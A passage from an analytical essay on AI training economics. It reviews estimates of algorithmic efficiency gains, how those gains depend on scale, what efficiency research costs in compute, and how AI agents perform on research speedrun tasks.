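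The available elasticity estimates are close to one or below it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found short-run elasticities just above one for language models and concluded that the scope for the Jevons paradox was limited. For cloud computing in general, *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's early service in 2013 and lower, more recent estimates of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5.

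Short-run estimates probably understate the long-run response, because customers need time to build new products around cheaper models. Zhang and colleagues found that the quality-adjusted price of AI services on OpenRouter fell by about 70% a year. Weekly use there grew nearly 14,000-fold between February 2024 and October 2026, from 12 billion to 164 trillion tokens. That is far more growth than the fall in price would produce under any of these elasticities. But the marketplace also gained new customers, and models became capable of new kinds of work, so the increase does not measure the response to price alone.

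These figures are all about using models, while the claim about training costs is about developing them. Use and development are connected because a developer that expects more customers has more reason to pay for a better model. No comparable estimate exists for how spending on training responds to efficiency.

### Saturation

Epoch AI's argument holds only if AI's economic value keeps growing, a condition the essay states. If AI has already reached most of its useful applications, better algorithms will mainly make the same products cheaper, and spending on computing will fall.

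The history of computing shows how this could happen. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, while the price of a computation fell enormously. After the dot-com crash the share fell, even though computers kept getting cheaper, and was about 0.6% when the essay appeared. One possible reason is that most people who wanted a computer already had one. A second phone adds little, however cheap it is, because a person can use only one at a time.

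The essay compares AI spending with this earlier period and argues that AI may avoid the same outcome because it can replace human labor. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware. If AI could do all the work those wages pay for, companies would have reason to spend comparable sums on computing.

The reply could be right, but the evidence for it is inconclusive. Spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved, so efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. But efficiency may not have caused the rise, since investors might have paid for larger models anyway. The same is true of the rapid growth in Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing bills since the essay appeared. The essay also points out that, before 2000, decades of data suggested that spending on computers would keep rising.

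AI performance on some tasks has already reached its ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A better algorithm for that task lets developers spend less but gives them no reason to train a larger model. If general-purpose models approached a similar limit, laboratories would have much more reason to use efficiency gains to cut spending, and smaller developers would catch up with the largest ones.

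## How fast training has become more efficient, and why the gain depends on scale

Testing whether high costs make efficiency improve faster requires measuring how fast it improves. Published estimates range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because researchers have measured different things, and partly because a method that saves little compute in a small training run can save a great deal in a large one.

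### Matching an old result with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made the simplest kind of measurement. They fixed a target and counted how much compute successive methods needed to reach it. The target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off the wave of interest in neural networks. (It had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time.) The two researchers, both at OpenAI, retrained later classifiers, mostly from public code, until each did as well, and calculated:

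training compute = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes through the data

EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It used half as many operations per pass and needed only one pass for every 22 of AlexNet's. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. Over the same seven years, chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient.

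Even this direct count depends on arbitrary choices. AlexNet was within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for lowering the later models' learning rate, which alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

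*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a statistical estimate of faster progress on the same image test. In that estimate, the required compute halves every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), or falls 2.5-fold a year.

### Separating algorithms from compute

Nobody can afford to retrain hundreds of language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead collected published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with a time trend to them:

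loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

effective data = actual data × e^(g × years)

Here g is the rate at which better methods increase the effective amount of data, and parameters have a similar term. The constants are the ones that best fit all the models together. The group could separate the effect of scale on the loss from the effect of time because the models included different sizes from the same year and the same size from different years. The group then calculated how much extra compute would have lowered the loss as much as a year of progress did.

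"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). This is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, which most writers round to three. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain. Later papers often give this figure for 2012–2023, which would imply a lower yearly rate.

No comparison in the group's data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold, less than half the 22,000 figure, and the group warned that some methods might help only at large scale. They also found that compute mattered more than algorithms, accounting for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance.

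The fit assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and that they choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and understates progress. If better algorithms lead laboratories to use less data, the fit overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether the correlation between algorithm quality and data was positive or negative.

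The size of the error depends on β, the sensitivity of the loss to data. Ho and colleagues' fit gives a β of about 0.04, while experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. Suppose the loss falls by 4% in a year among models of the same size. With a β of 0.04, matching that reduction would take 2.8 times the data, so the year looks like 2.8-fold progress, but with a β of 0.37 it would take only 12% more data. Whitfill's first rough estimate, based on these two values, is that the rate of progress is overstated by a factor of nine, which would turn 2.7-fold a year into about 1.1-fold.

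That correction is probably too large. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss, the part of the loss that no model can remove. This makes the total loss look less sensitive to both data and time, and the two errors largely cancel when one sensitivity is divided by the other. Whitfill also notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

The direction of the bias in the 2024 estimate depends on how companies respond to efficiency gains. The estimate is too low if Amodei is right that they put every saving into a larger run, because good algorithms and large runs then go together, and too high if they use the savings to spend less.

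### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly measure performance by benchmark scores instead of loss, which lets them count some of the gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures performance by the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long the same tasks take people. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute [MIRI], 2025) tracks the least compute any developer had used to match a given score.

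Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, reviewed this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a personal best guess for all of training, including post-training. Patel and Han (2026) trained their own small models, and their estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* is at the low end.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | pretraining at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
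| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | length of tasks agents complete | 3- to 3.5-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | combined benchmarks | 6-, 10- or 20-fold, by method |
| Epoch AI | best guess for all training | 10-fold (80% range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Amodei's guess, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes from 2025, was about fourfold.

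The high estimates are based on few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that comparison implies that training became five times as efficient in a month, which would be a 244-million-fold gain over a year.

Catching up is also easier than leading because a follower can use distillation, which trains a model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The compute used to train the teacher is usually left out of the follower's total. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Distillation saves the follower compute, but it does not help anyone train the first model to reach a given level of performance.

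Post-training has brought large gains too. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer. But developers publish so little about post-training compute that nobody has a reliable yearly rate for these gains. The only direct figure is Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year, for which the company gives no reasoning.

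### How much of the gain is better data

Patel and Han tested how much of the progress in pretraining comes from better data. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

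The result supports Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, which objects to calling all progress that compute does not explain "algorithmic". Better data still counts as efficiency in the sense used here, but OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, so part of the measured saving in compute reflects costs that have shifted from compute to data.

Patel and Han doubt that careful selection of text matters as much for large models as for small ones. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so the quality of each document matters, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and may do worse if developers discard too much text.

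### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to determine by experiment which inventions produced the estimated 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Their co-author Neil Thompson also worked on that estimate, and his 2020 paper helped start the argument about cost.

They began with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, often an older one, and measured the compute-equivalent gain of the newer component at a fixed loss.

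The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that rescales the numbers inside the network. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave a 1.67-fold gain, a better way of marking each token's position gave 1.44-fold, and a different activation function (the formula applied to each number) gave 1.17-fold. The choice of schedule for slowing the learning made less than a 5% difference. Together, the tested changes accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

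The gains from individual changes also did not multiply when combined. When the group restored four older components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate effects predicts a factor of 3.55. Moving from the LSTM, the standard language model before the transformer, to the modern transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the parts.

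Their explanation is that the components of a modern model suit each other. They compare the test to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Removing parts one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributed. Patel and Han found a similar shortfall. Multiplying their gains from data and recipes gives a 44-fold improvement, but the newest recipe on the newest text was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe on the oldest text.

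An earlier small-scale experiment also found modest gains. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that three well-known improvements together increased training efficiency 3.5-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then included other researchers' findings on changes they could not test themselves: mixture of experts (about twofold), better data (up to threefold) and better ways of cutting text into tokens (about 1.6-fold). Together with the measured 7.9-fold gain, these multiply to 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

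### Gains that grow with the run

The missing factor could come from methods that save a larger share of compute in larger runs. To allow for this, Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss, the new one needs C ÷ f(C), where the gain f(C) can rise or fall as C grows.

They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a power law to the best results of each. With the irreducible loss of 1.9 subtracted, the fits are:

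transformer: loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Ten times the compute cuts this loss by 19% for the transformer but only 14% for the LSTM, so the LSTM falls further behind as the target loss gets lower. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Based on the ratio of the two exponents, this multiple grows with about the 0.39th power of the transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the efficiency gain by about 2.4.

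By contrast, the other architectural changes save about the same proportion at every size, since a transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093.

The group identified another saving that grows with scale, which came from correcting a mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the rule in 2020. It implied that a lab with 100 times the compute should use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, roughly tenfold each, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

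Later work traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's experiments. In small runs, the two rules recommend similar models, and following the wrong one costs almost nothing. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the waste:

| Compute of the run | Saving from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | almost none |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.9-fold |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7-fold |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3-fold |

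They do not know which rule most developers actually followed, so this is the saving available to a developer who had been using Kaplan's.

Finally, the group extended all of these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. (GPT-4 used about 1,600 times as much.) Because gains multiply, they compared the contributions on a logarithmic scale:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total (log scale) |
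|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade of progress might have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than chips improved over the same time. The reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the group suggests that better data, better tokens, many small inventions or an error in the exponents might explain the gap.

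### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments were very small, with at most 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and the final runs took three days on eight old chips. Estimating the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP requires extending a fitted line by roughly five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimate. When the group changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total efficiency gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

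The comparison with the LSTM is also uncertain. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. But the group trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers are thought to help most on long texts, so the test may understate their lead.

Earlier research is divided on whether changing a model's design can change the exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* reported in 2017 that design changes had little effect on it, while a 2021 study of speech found that transformers scale better than LSTMs.

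In Epoch AI's review, which used an earlier version of the results, Ho accepts that they are considerable evidence that the gains depend on scale, but calls the extrapolation heroic. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that the experiments may even understate scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a constant twofold saving. Two other studies found that its advantage grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimates it at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning probably works better in larger models, because training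 can only reward success at a task if the model sometimes succeeds, but it found no conclusive evidence for this.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This suggests that progress at a fixed, fairly low level of performance has not been slow. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the gain came from the switch from LSTMs. Software that keeps chips busier also shortens training without reducing the number of operations, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

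There is good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least over the range tested. The 88% figure is much less certain, and it applies to pretraining up to 2023, before reasoning models.

### Scale as a cause of efficiency

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, high spending can raise measured efficiency even if no one is trying to save. Suppose a laboratory adopts the transformer and then invents nothing, but increases its training compute 4.1-fold a year, the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. By their calculation, its efficiency would rise 63% a year relative to an LSTM, though it would not rise relative to an ordinary transformer.

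If a laboratory makes one algorithmic invention whose benefit grows with scale, and then trains each new model with more compute, its efficiency gains will keep growing. An outside researcher who fits a time trend to its models would report steady algorithmic progress, even though the later gains came from the added compute.

More spending on training does make measured efficiency improve faster, which supports a version of the speed claim. But the cause is the amount of compute the money buys, not the pressure to save money. If chips became more expensive and the laboratory responded with smaller runs, its measured efficiency would fall. The fitted exponents imply that if a developer cut the compute for its transformer runs tenfold, its effective compute, measured as the compute an LSTM would need to match its results, would fall 24-fold.

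A developer that stops scaling keeps the efficiency gain it has made but gives up the yearly increase. To keep improving, it has to find methods that work better at its current scale.

Acemoglu found that scarcity discourages inventions that make the scarce input more valuable. A method that helps mainly in huge training runs is such an invention, because it makes additional chips more valuable. A laboratory that cannot get those chips therefore has little reason to look for such a method.

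Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show the consequences:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and better algorithms can't raise it. Doubling compute to 20 raises capability to 400.

But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that depend on scale because compute was growing. A method that needs a larger run is worth finding while budgets rise every year, and laboratories can test whether it works. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as some university groups already do. In that case, the past record would exaggerate how much progress depends on scale. This explanation is plausible and close to what induced innovation predicts, but they do not test it.

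### Whether efficiency sped up as bills grew

If high costs make efficiency improve faster, the yearly rate should have risen along with training bills. Ho and colleagues looked for such a change by estimating separate rates before and after a cutoff year, using cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but usually only slightly. The difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but cautioned that their data could not rule out a smaller one.

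The test also ends too early to show whether the high cost of training frontier models drives algorithmic efficiency. Its last cutoff is 2020, when GPT-3, the best-known expensive model, cost a few million dollars to train. Its data end in 2023, just as $100 million training runs were appearing.

Estimates of the efficiency gain are about threefold a year up to 2023 and perhaps tenfold a year since, but they use different measures. The older estimate is based on pretraining loss, while the newer ones are based on benchmark scores, which also benefit from post-training, distillation and training aimed at the tests. Ho considers it possible that progress has sped up in recent years, but no study has applied one method to both periods, so the size of any increase is unknown.

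Even a clear acceleration would not show that cost caused it, because nearly everything in the field has grown at the same time. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 2.7-fold, an analyst could say that efficiency rises 2.7-fold with each year, or that it rises about 0.7% with each 1% of additional compute. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, but if compute stopped growing, efficiency would keep rising at the same rate under the first and stop rising under the second. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume a link of the second kind in their forecast, so a slowdown in compute growth also slows algorithmic progress.

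The causation could also run the other way, as Epoch AI argued that better algorithms make larger runs more worthwhile. Or a third factor, such as growing investment, could drive both, since it paid for researchers as well as chips. Hernandez and Brown noted that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and thought this growth had probably helped to keep efficiency improving.

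A steady rate of progress is also not evidence against the claim that rising training costs drive efficiency gains. If each new saving is harder to find than the last, research effort has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. Rising costs could have prompted that extra effort and so kept progress from slowing.

To separate these explanations, researchers need cases where compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of algorithms. Whitfill recommends either running experiments that assign compute at random or studying an outside event that changes how much compute some laboratories can use but not others.

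## What efficiency research itself costs

Finding a more efficient method takes computing as well as researchers. If it takes little computing, a laboratory facing a large training bill can cheaply look for ways to reduce it. But if researchers have to test each idea in runs nearly as large as the final one, rising training costs make savings more expensive to find as well as more valuable.

### The price of 36 published methods

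*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used to develop 36 methods for pretraining language models. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, wanted to know whether a legal limit on compute would stop algorithms from improving. The methods were all used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, and some were carried over from those models' predecessors.

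For each method, Barnett estimated the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison, and added up the results. Barnett also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips, because some methods need many chips for a short time. Some of the 36 methods keep chips busier or let a model handle longer texts without saving any operations, so they don't count as algorithmic efficiency in the sense used here.

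The dollar figures below apply the earlier rental formula to Barnett's estimates, assuming H100s at 40% utilization and $2 an hour:

| Method | Year | FLOP | Cost at recent prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $56 |
| FlashAttention, which compares tokens with less use of memory | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $870 |
| Chinchilla rule for dividing compute | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | $147,000 |
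| DeepSeekMoE, a form of mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | $167,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $540,000 |

Multi-token prediction is the most expensive entry in the catalogue. All the listed experiments together took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 4% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and would cost about $2 million.

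Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers did not have to train a whole model to check that the result was as good. But the experiments often needed a lot of hardware. Those for ZeRO, which saves memory when many chips train one model together, used chips with a combined peak speed equal to that of about 50 H100s.

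Among the other 27 methods, the compute used to develop a method grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Barnett puts the growth in operations per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing a method roughly doubled each year. Compute for frontier training runs grew faster, at four- to fivefold a year, so these experiments became smaller relative to the models they were meant to improve. Part of the growth in the experiments' compute may have occurred because researchers had more available, not because they needed more, since those with larger clusters tended to run larger experiments.

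Barnett concludes that about half of the methods would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 (roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP), and that about half would have been possible on eight H100s. A method can meet one of these limits but not the other, as ZeRO does.

The result depends heavily on older methods. All eight entries from 2024 used more compute than GPT-2, and seven used at least 30 times as much. None of the eight has a hardware figure, so the finding about eight H100s does not cover the newest work in the catalogue. If the trends continued to 2028, the median method that takes measurable compute would need 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $1.4 million at the same prices. That is expensive for a university but a small expense for a company that spends billions on R&D compute.

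### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out most failures. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much papers omit. The researchers asked first authors how many chips they had used and compared the answers with their papers. For the 140 papers where this comparison was possible, 46% of first authors reported using more chips than the paper stated and 15% reported using fewer. Some explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper.

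Company spending suggests that the published experiments leave out a much larger cost. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final training runs, about two thousand times the cost of all 36 sets of published experiments. Much of that money went to work other than efficiency research, but the gap is too large to treat the cost of the published experiments as the full cost of that research.

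The catalogue also covers only the paper that introduced each method, not the earlier research it built on or later tests of whether the method still worked in larger models. Those later tests matter because efficiency gains can depend on scale. The $56 worth of experiments behind the transformer could not have shown how it would perform in a run with a million times as much compute.

Small experiments sometimes produce methods that work at large scale. Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. According to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI agents, Muon was later used to train two frontier-scale Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But in a second study, METR (2026) warns that developers may not be able to measure a pretraining method's effect on a frontier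 model accurately until they have spent millions of dollars on training.

The catalogue covers only pretraining and only two families of open models, which makes it even less representative. It misses whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek invented five of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3.

Efficiency research may need less compute than researchers have used, because those with plenty of chips had little reason to economize on experiments. If chips became scarce, they could test ideas in smaller models and stop unpromising runs earlier. Barnett expects that they would also look for different kinds of methods that take less compute to develop and are more useful in small runs.

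The catalogue is therefore good evidence that a promising idea can be cheap to find, at least before 2024, but weak evidence about the cost of confirming that the idea works in a frontier run.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

When computing becomes expensive, a laboratory could hire more researchers to choose experiments more carefully, so that it needs to run fewer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this works by estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing in AI research. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other.

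They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their first version, research output depends on staff and on the total compute available for research. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will then follow this rule:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The slope of the line through the data, σ, is 2.58, which means that researchers and computing can easily substitute for each other.

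In the second version, what matters is how many experiments close to frontier scale a laboratory can run:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute of the frontier model

The constant x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. This version adds frontier training compute to the equation, which lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

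A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose a laboratory's staff and wages stay the same while the price of an operation halves, and the laboratory increases both its final run and its research compute tenfold. If research compute is measured in operations, the price halves and the laboratory uses ten times as much per researcher. It therefore responds very strongly to price, and σ is about 3.3. If research compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, each experiment becomes five times as expensive, because it needs ten times the operations at half the price. The laboratory still runs as many experiments per researcher as before, so it does not respond to price at all, and σ is zero.

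The difference matters a great deal when computing becomes expensive. Take a laboratory that spends half of a fixed research budget on staff and half on computing, and treat the second estimate as zero:

| Change | Research lost if σ is 2.58 | Research lost if σ is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing becomes ten times as expensive | 34% | 82% |
| Frontier runs grow tenfold at the same price per operation | none | 82% |

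The second row is closer to what has happened in AI, where bills rose because runs grew. If the second version is right, larger runs make efficiency research both more valuable and more expensive. In this example, a method that saves 1% of a final run is worth ten times as much as before, but the research to find it costs 5.5 times as much. The laboratory has more reason to look for savings, consistent with the effort claim, but it must increase its research budget 5.5-fold to do the same amount of research. The speed claim follows only if the budget rises by more than that.

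Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every laboratory in every year. Judging by the company accounts, the ratio is very different, with about nine dollars of other R&D compute for every dollar of final runs. A wrong ratio would not affect σ if it were constant, because only changes over time matter. But in the second version, a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, which is part of what the study was trying to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

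The first version has a different weakness. If total compute were what mattered, adding the size of the frontier run to the equation should have left σ about the same, but it did not. Both versions also have data problems, because the staff numbers include people who do no research and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that better evidence will have to come from experiments, because the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realize.

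### What researchers choose to work on

In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues classified 60 papers from three leading conferences by the main contribution each claimed. Among the sampled papers, 90% of those from ACL (language), 80% from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% from CVPR (computer vision) aimed to improve accuracy. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a new efficiency result.

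The group called the dominant approach "Red AI", the purchase of better results with more computing, and summarized its cost in a formula:

cost of a result ∝ E × D × H

E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments. They found that most efficiency work in computer vision reduced only E, usually so that a finished model could run on a phone or in a car. This work may not reduce the cost of training.

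Sixty papers are a very small sample, and the result depends on counting only each paper's main contribution. More than half of the NeurIPS papers included mathematical results on how fast a method learns, which is a form of efficiency, but few presented these results as their main point. *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (2022) objects to the focus on a single main contribution for a similar reason. The count also predates GPT-3, so it cannot show how researchers responded to $100 million training runs.

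Later counts measure different things. *On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (2023) examined 20 widely used benchmarks and found that over 80% of papers reported accuracy rather than efficiency. For ten of the benchmarks, nobody had reported efficiency. *Green AI* (2025), a review with the same main title as the 2019 paper, found 24 articles from 2024 on measuring AI's energy use, up from six in 2019. That growth is slow for a field expanding as quickly as AI. In Hao and colleagues' data, papers on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) rose from 2% of accepted conference papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

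Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms such as "quantization" and "training cost". They found that research output on saving compute rose in China relative to the United States after the American chip controls of October 2022.

This fits the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency research but can't establish it, because the group compared the number of efficiency papers from each country instead of their share of its AI research. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers, 10% of them on efficiency, and China then doubles its output while the share stays at 10%. China's lead in efficiency papers rises from zero to 100, although its researchers' priorities haven't changed. China's output of AI research did grow quickly in these years.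 The group also counted each author separately, so larger teams would raise the total. Only one of its six categories concerns the compute used for training.

Surveys suggest that many researchers who are short of computing power avoid pretraining altogether. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of respondents had access to fewer than eight GPUs, and only about 2% had a thousand or more. Many could only fine-tune models that others had trained. Hao and colleagues found that the typical foundation-model paper used four GPUs. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pretraining, while 49% dealt with using finished models.

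Such researchers still do useful work on efficiency. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) lists model compression and efficiency among the fields where small investments in computing bring good returns, and credits universities with significant results in this area. But compression mostly makes trained models cheaper to use, so a shortage of chips can increase the number of efficiency papers without much effect on the cost of training frontier models.

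Paper counts also give little idea of what happens inside companies. In Hao and colleagues' data, universities produced more than three times as many foundation-model papers as companies, yet company researchers developed 29 of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue. A count gives a minor compression study the same weight as a method that saves tens of millions of dollars. It also misses any method a company keeps secret, and companies have more reason to keep a method secret when it saves them more money.

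### What AI agents change

AI agents may make efficiency research cheaper by doing some of the researchers' work. OpenAI says its researchers use its model GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, including to run experiments, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, has already found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. A 1% saving on a $100 million run would be worth $1 million.

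METR interviewed two frequent contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun and estimated that each further 1% cut in training time takes about 16 hours of human labor, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI agents the same task. The best agents achieved more than people for the same money on budgets up to about $3,000, but people achieved more on larger budgets. Two older models made no real progress.

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful because the agents had constant access to 32 H100s. Still, if agents make research labor very cheap, computing would make up most of the remaining cost, and a rise in its price would affect research more than it does now.

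Agents have improved quickly on this kind of task. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al.) found that leading models struggled to reproduce known speedups even when given detailed hints. In a later test, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models competed without internet access to reduce the number of training steps in a version of the speedrun. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, cutting the count from 3,290 to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. It used about 1,700 chip-hours.

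The agents in that test combined and adjusted techniques similar to known ones, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The best models stood out mainly for their careful experiments. Prime Intellect, an AI company, doubts that methods from such a contest would necessarily work in large models.

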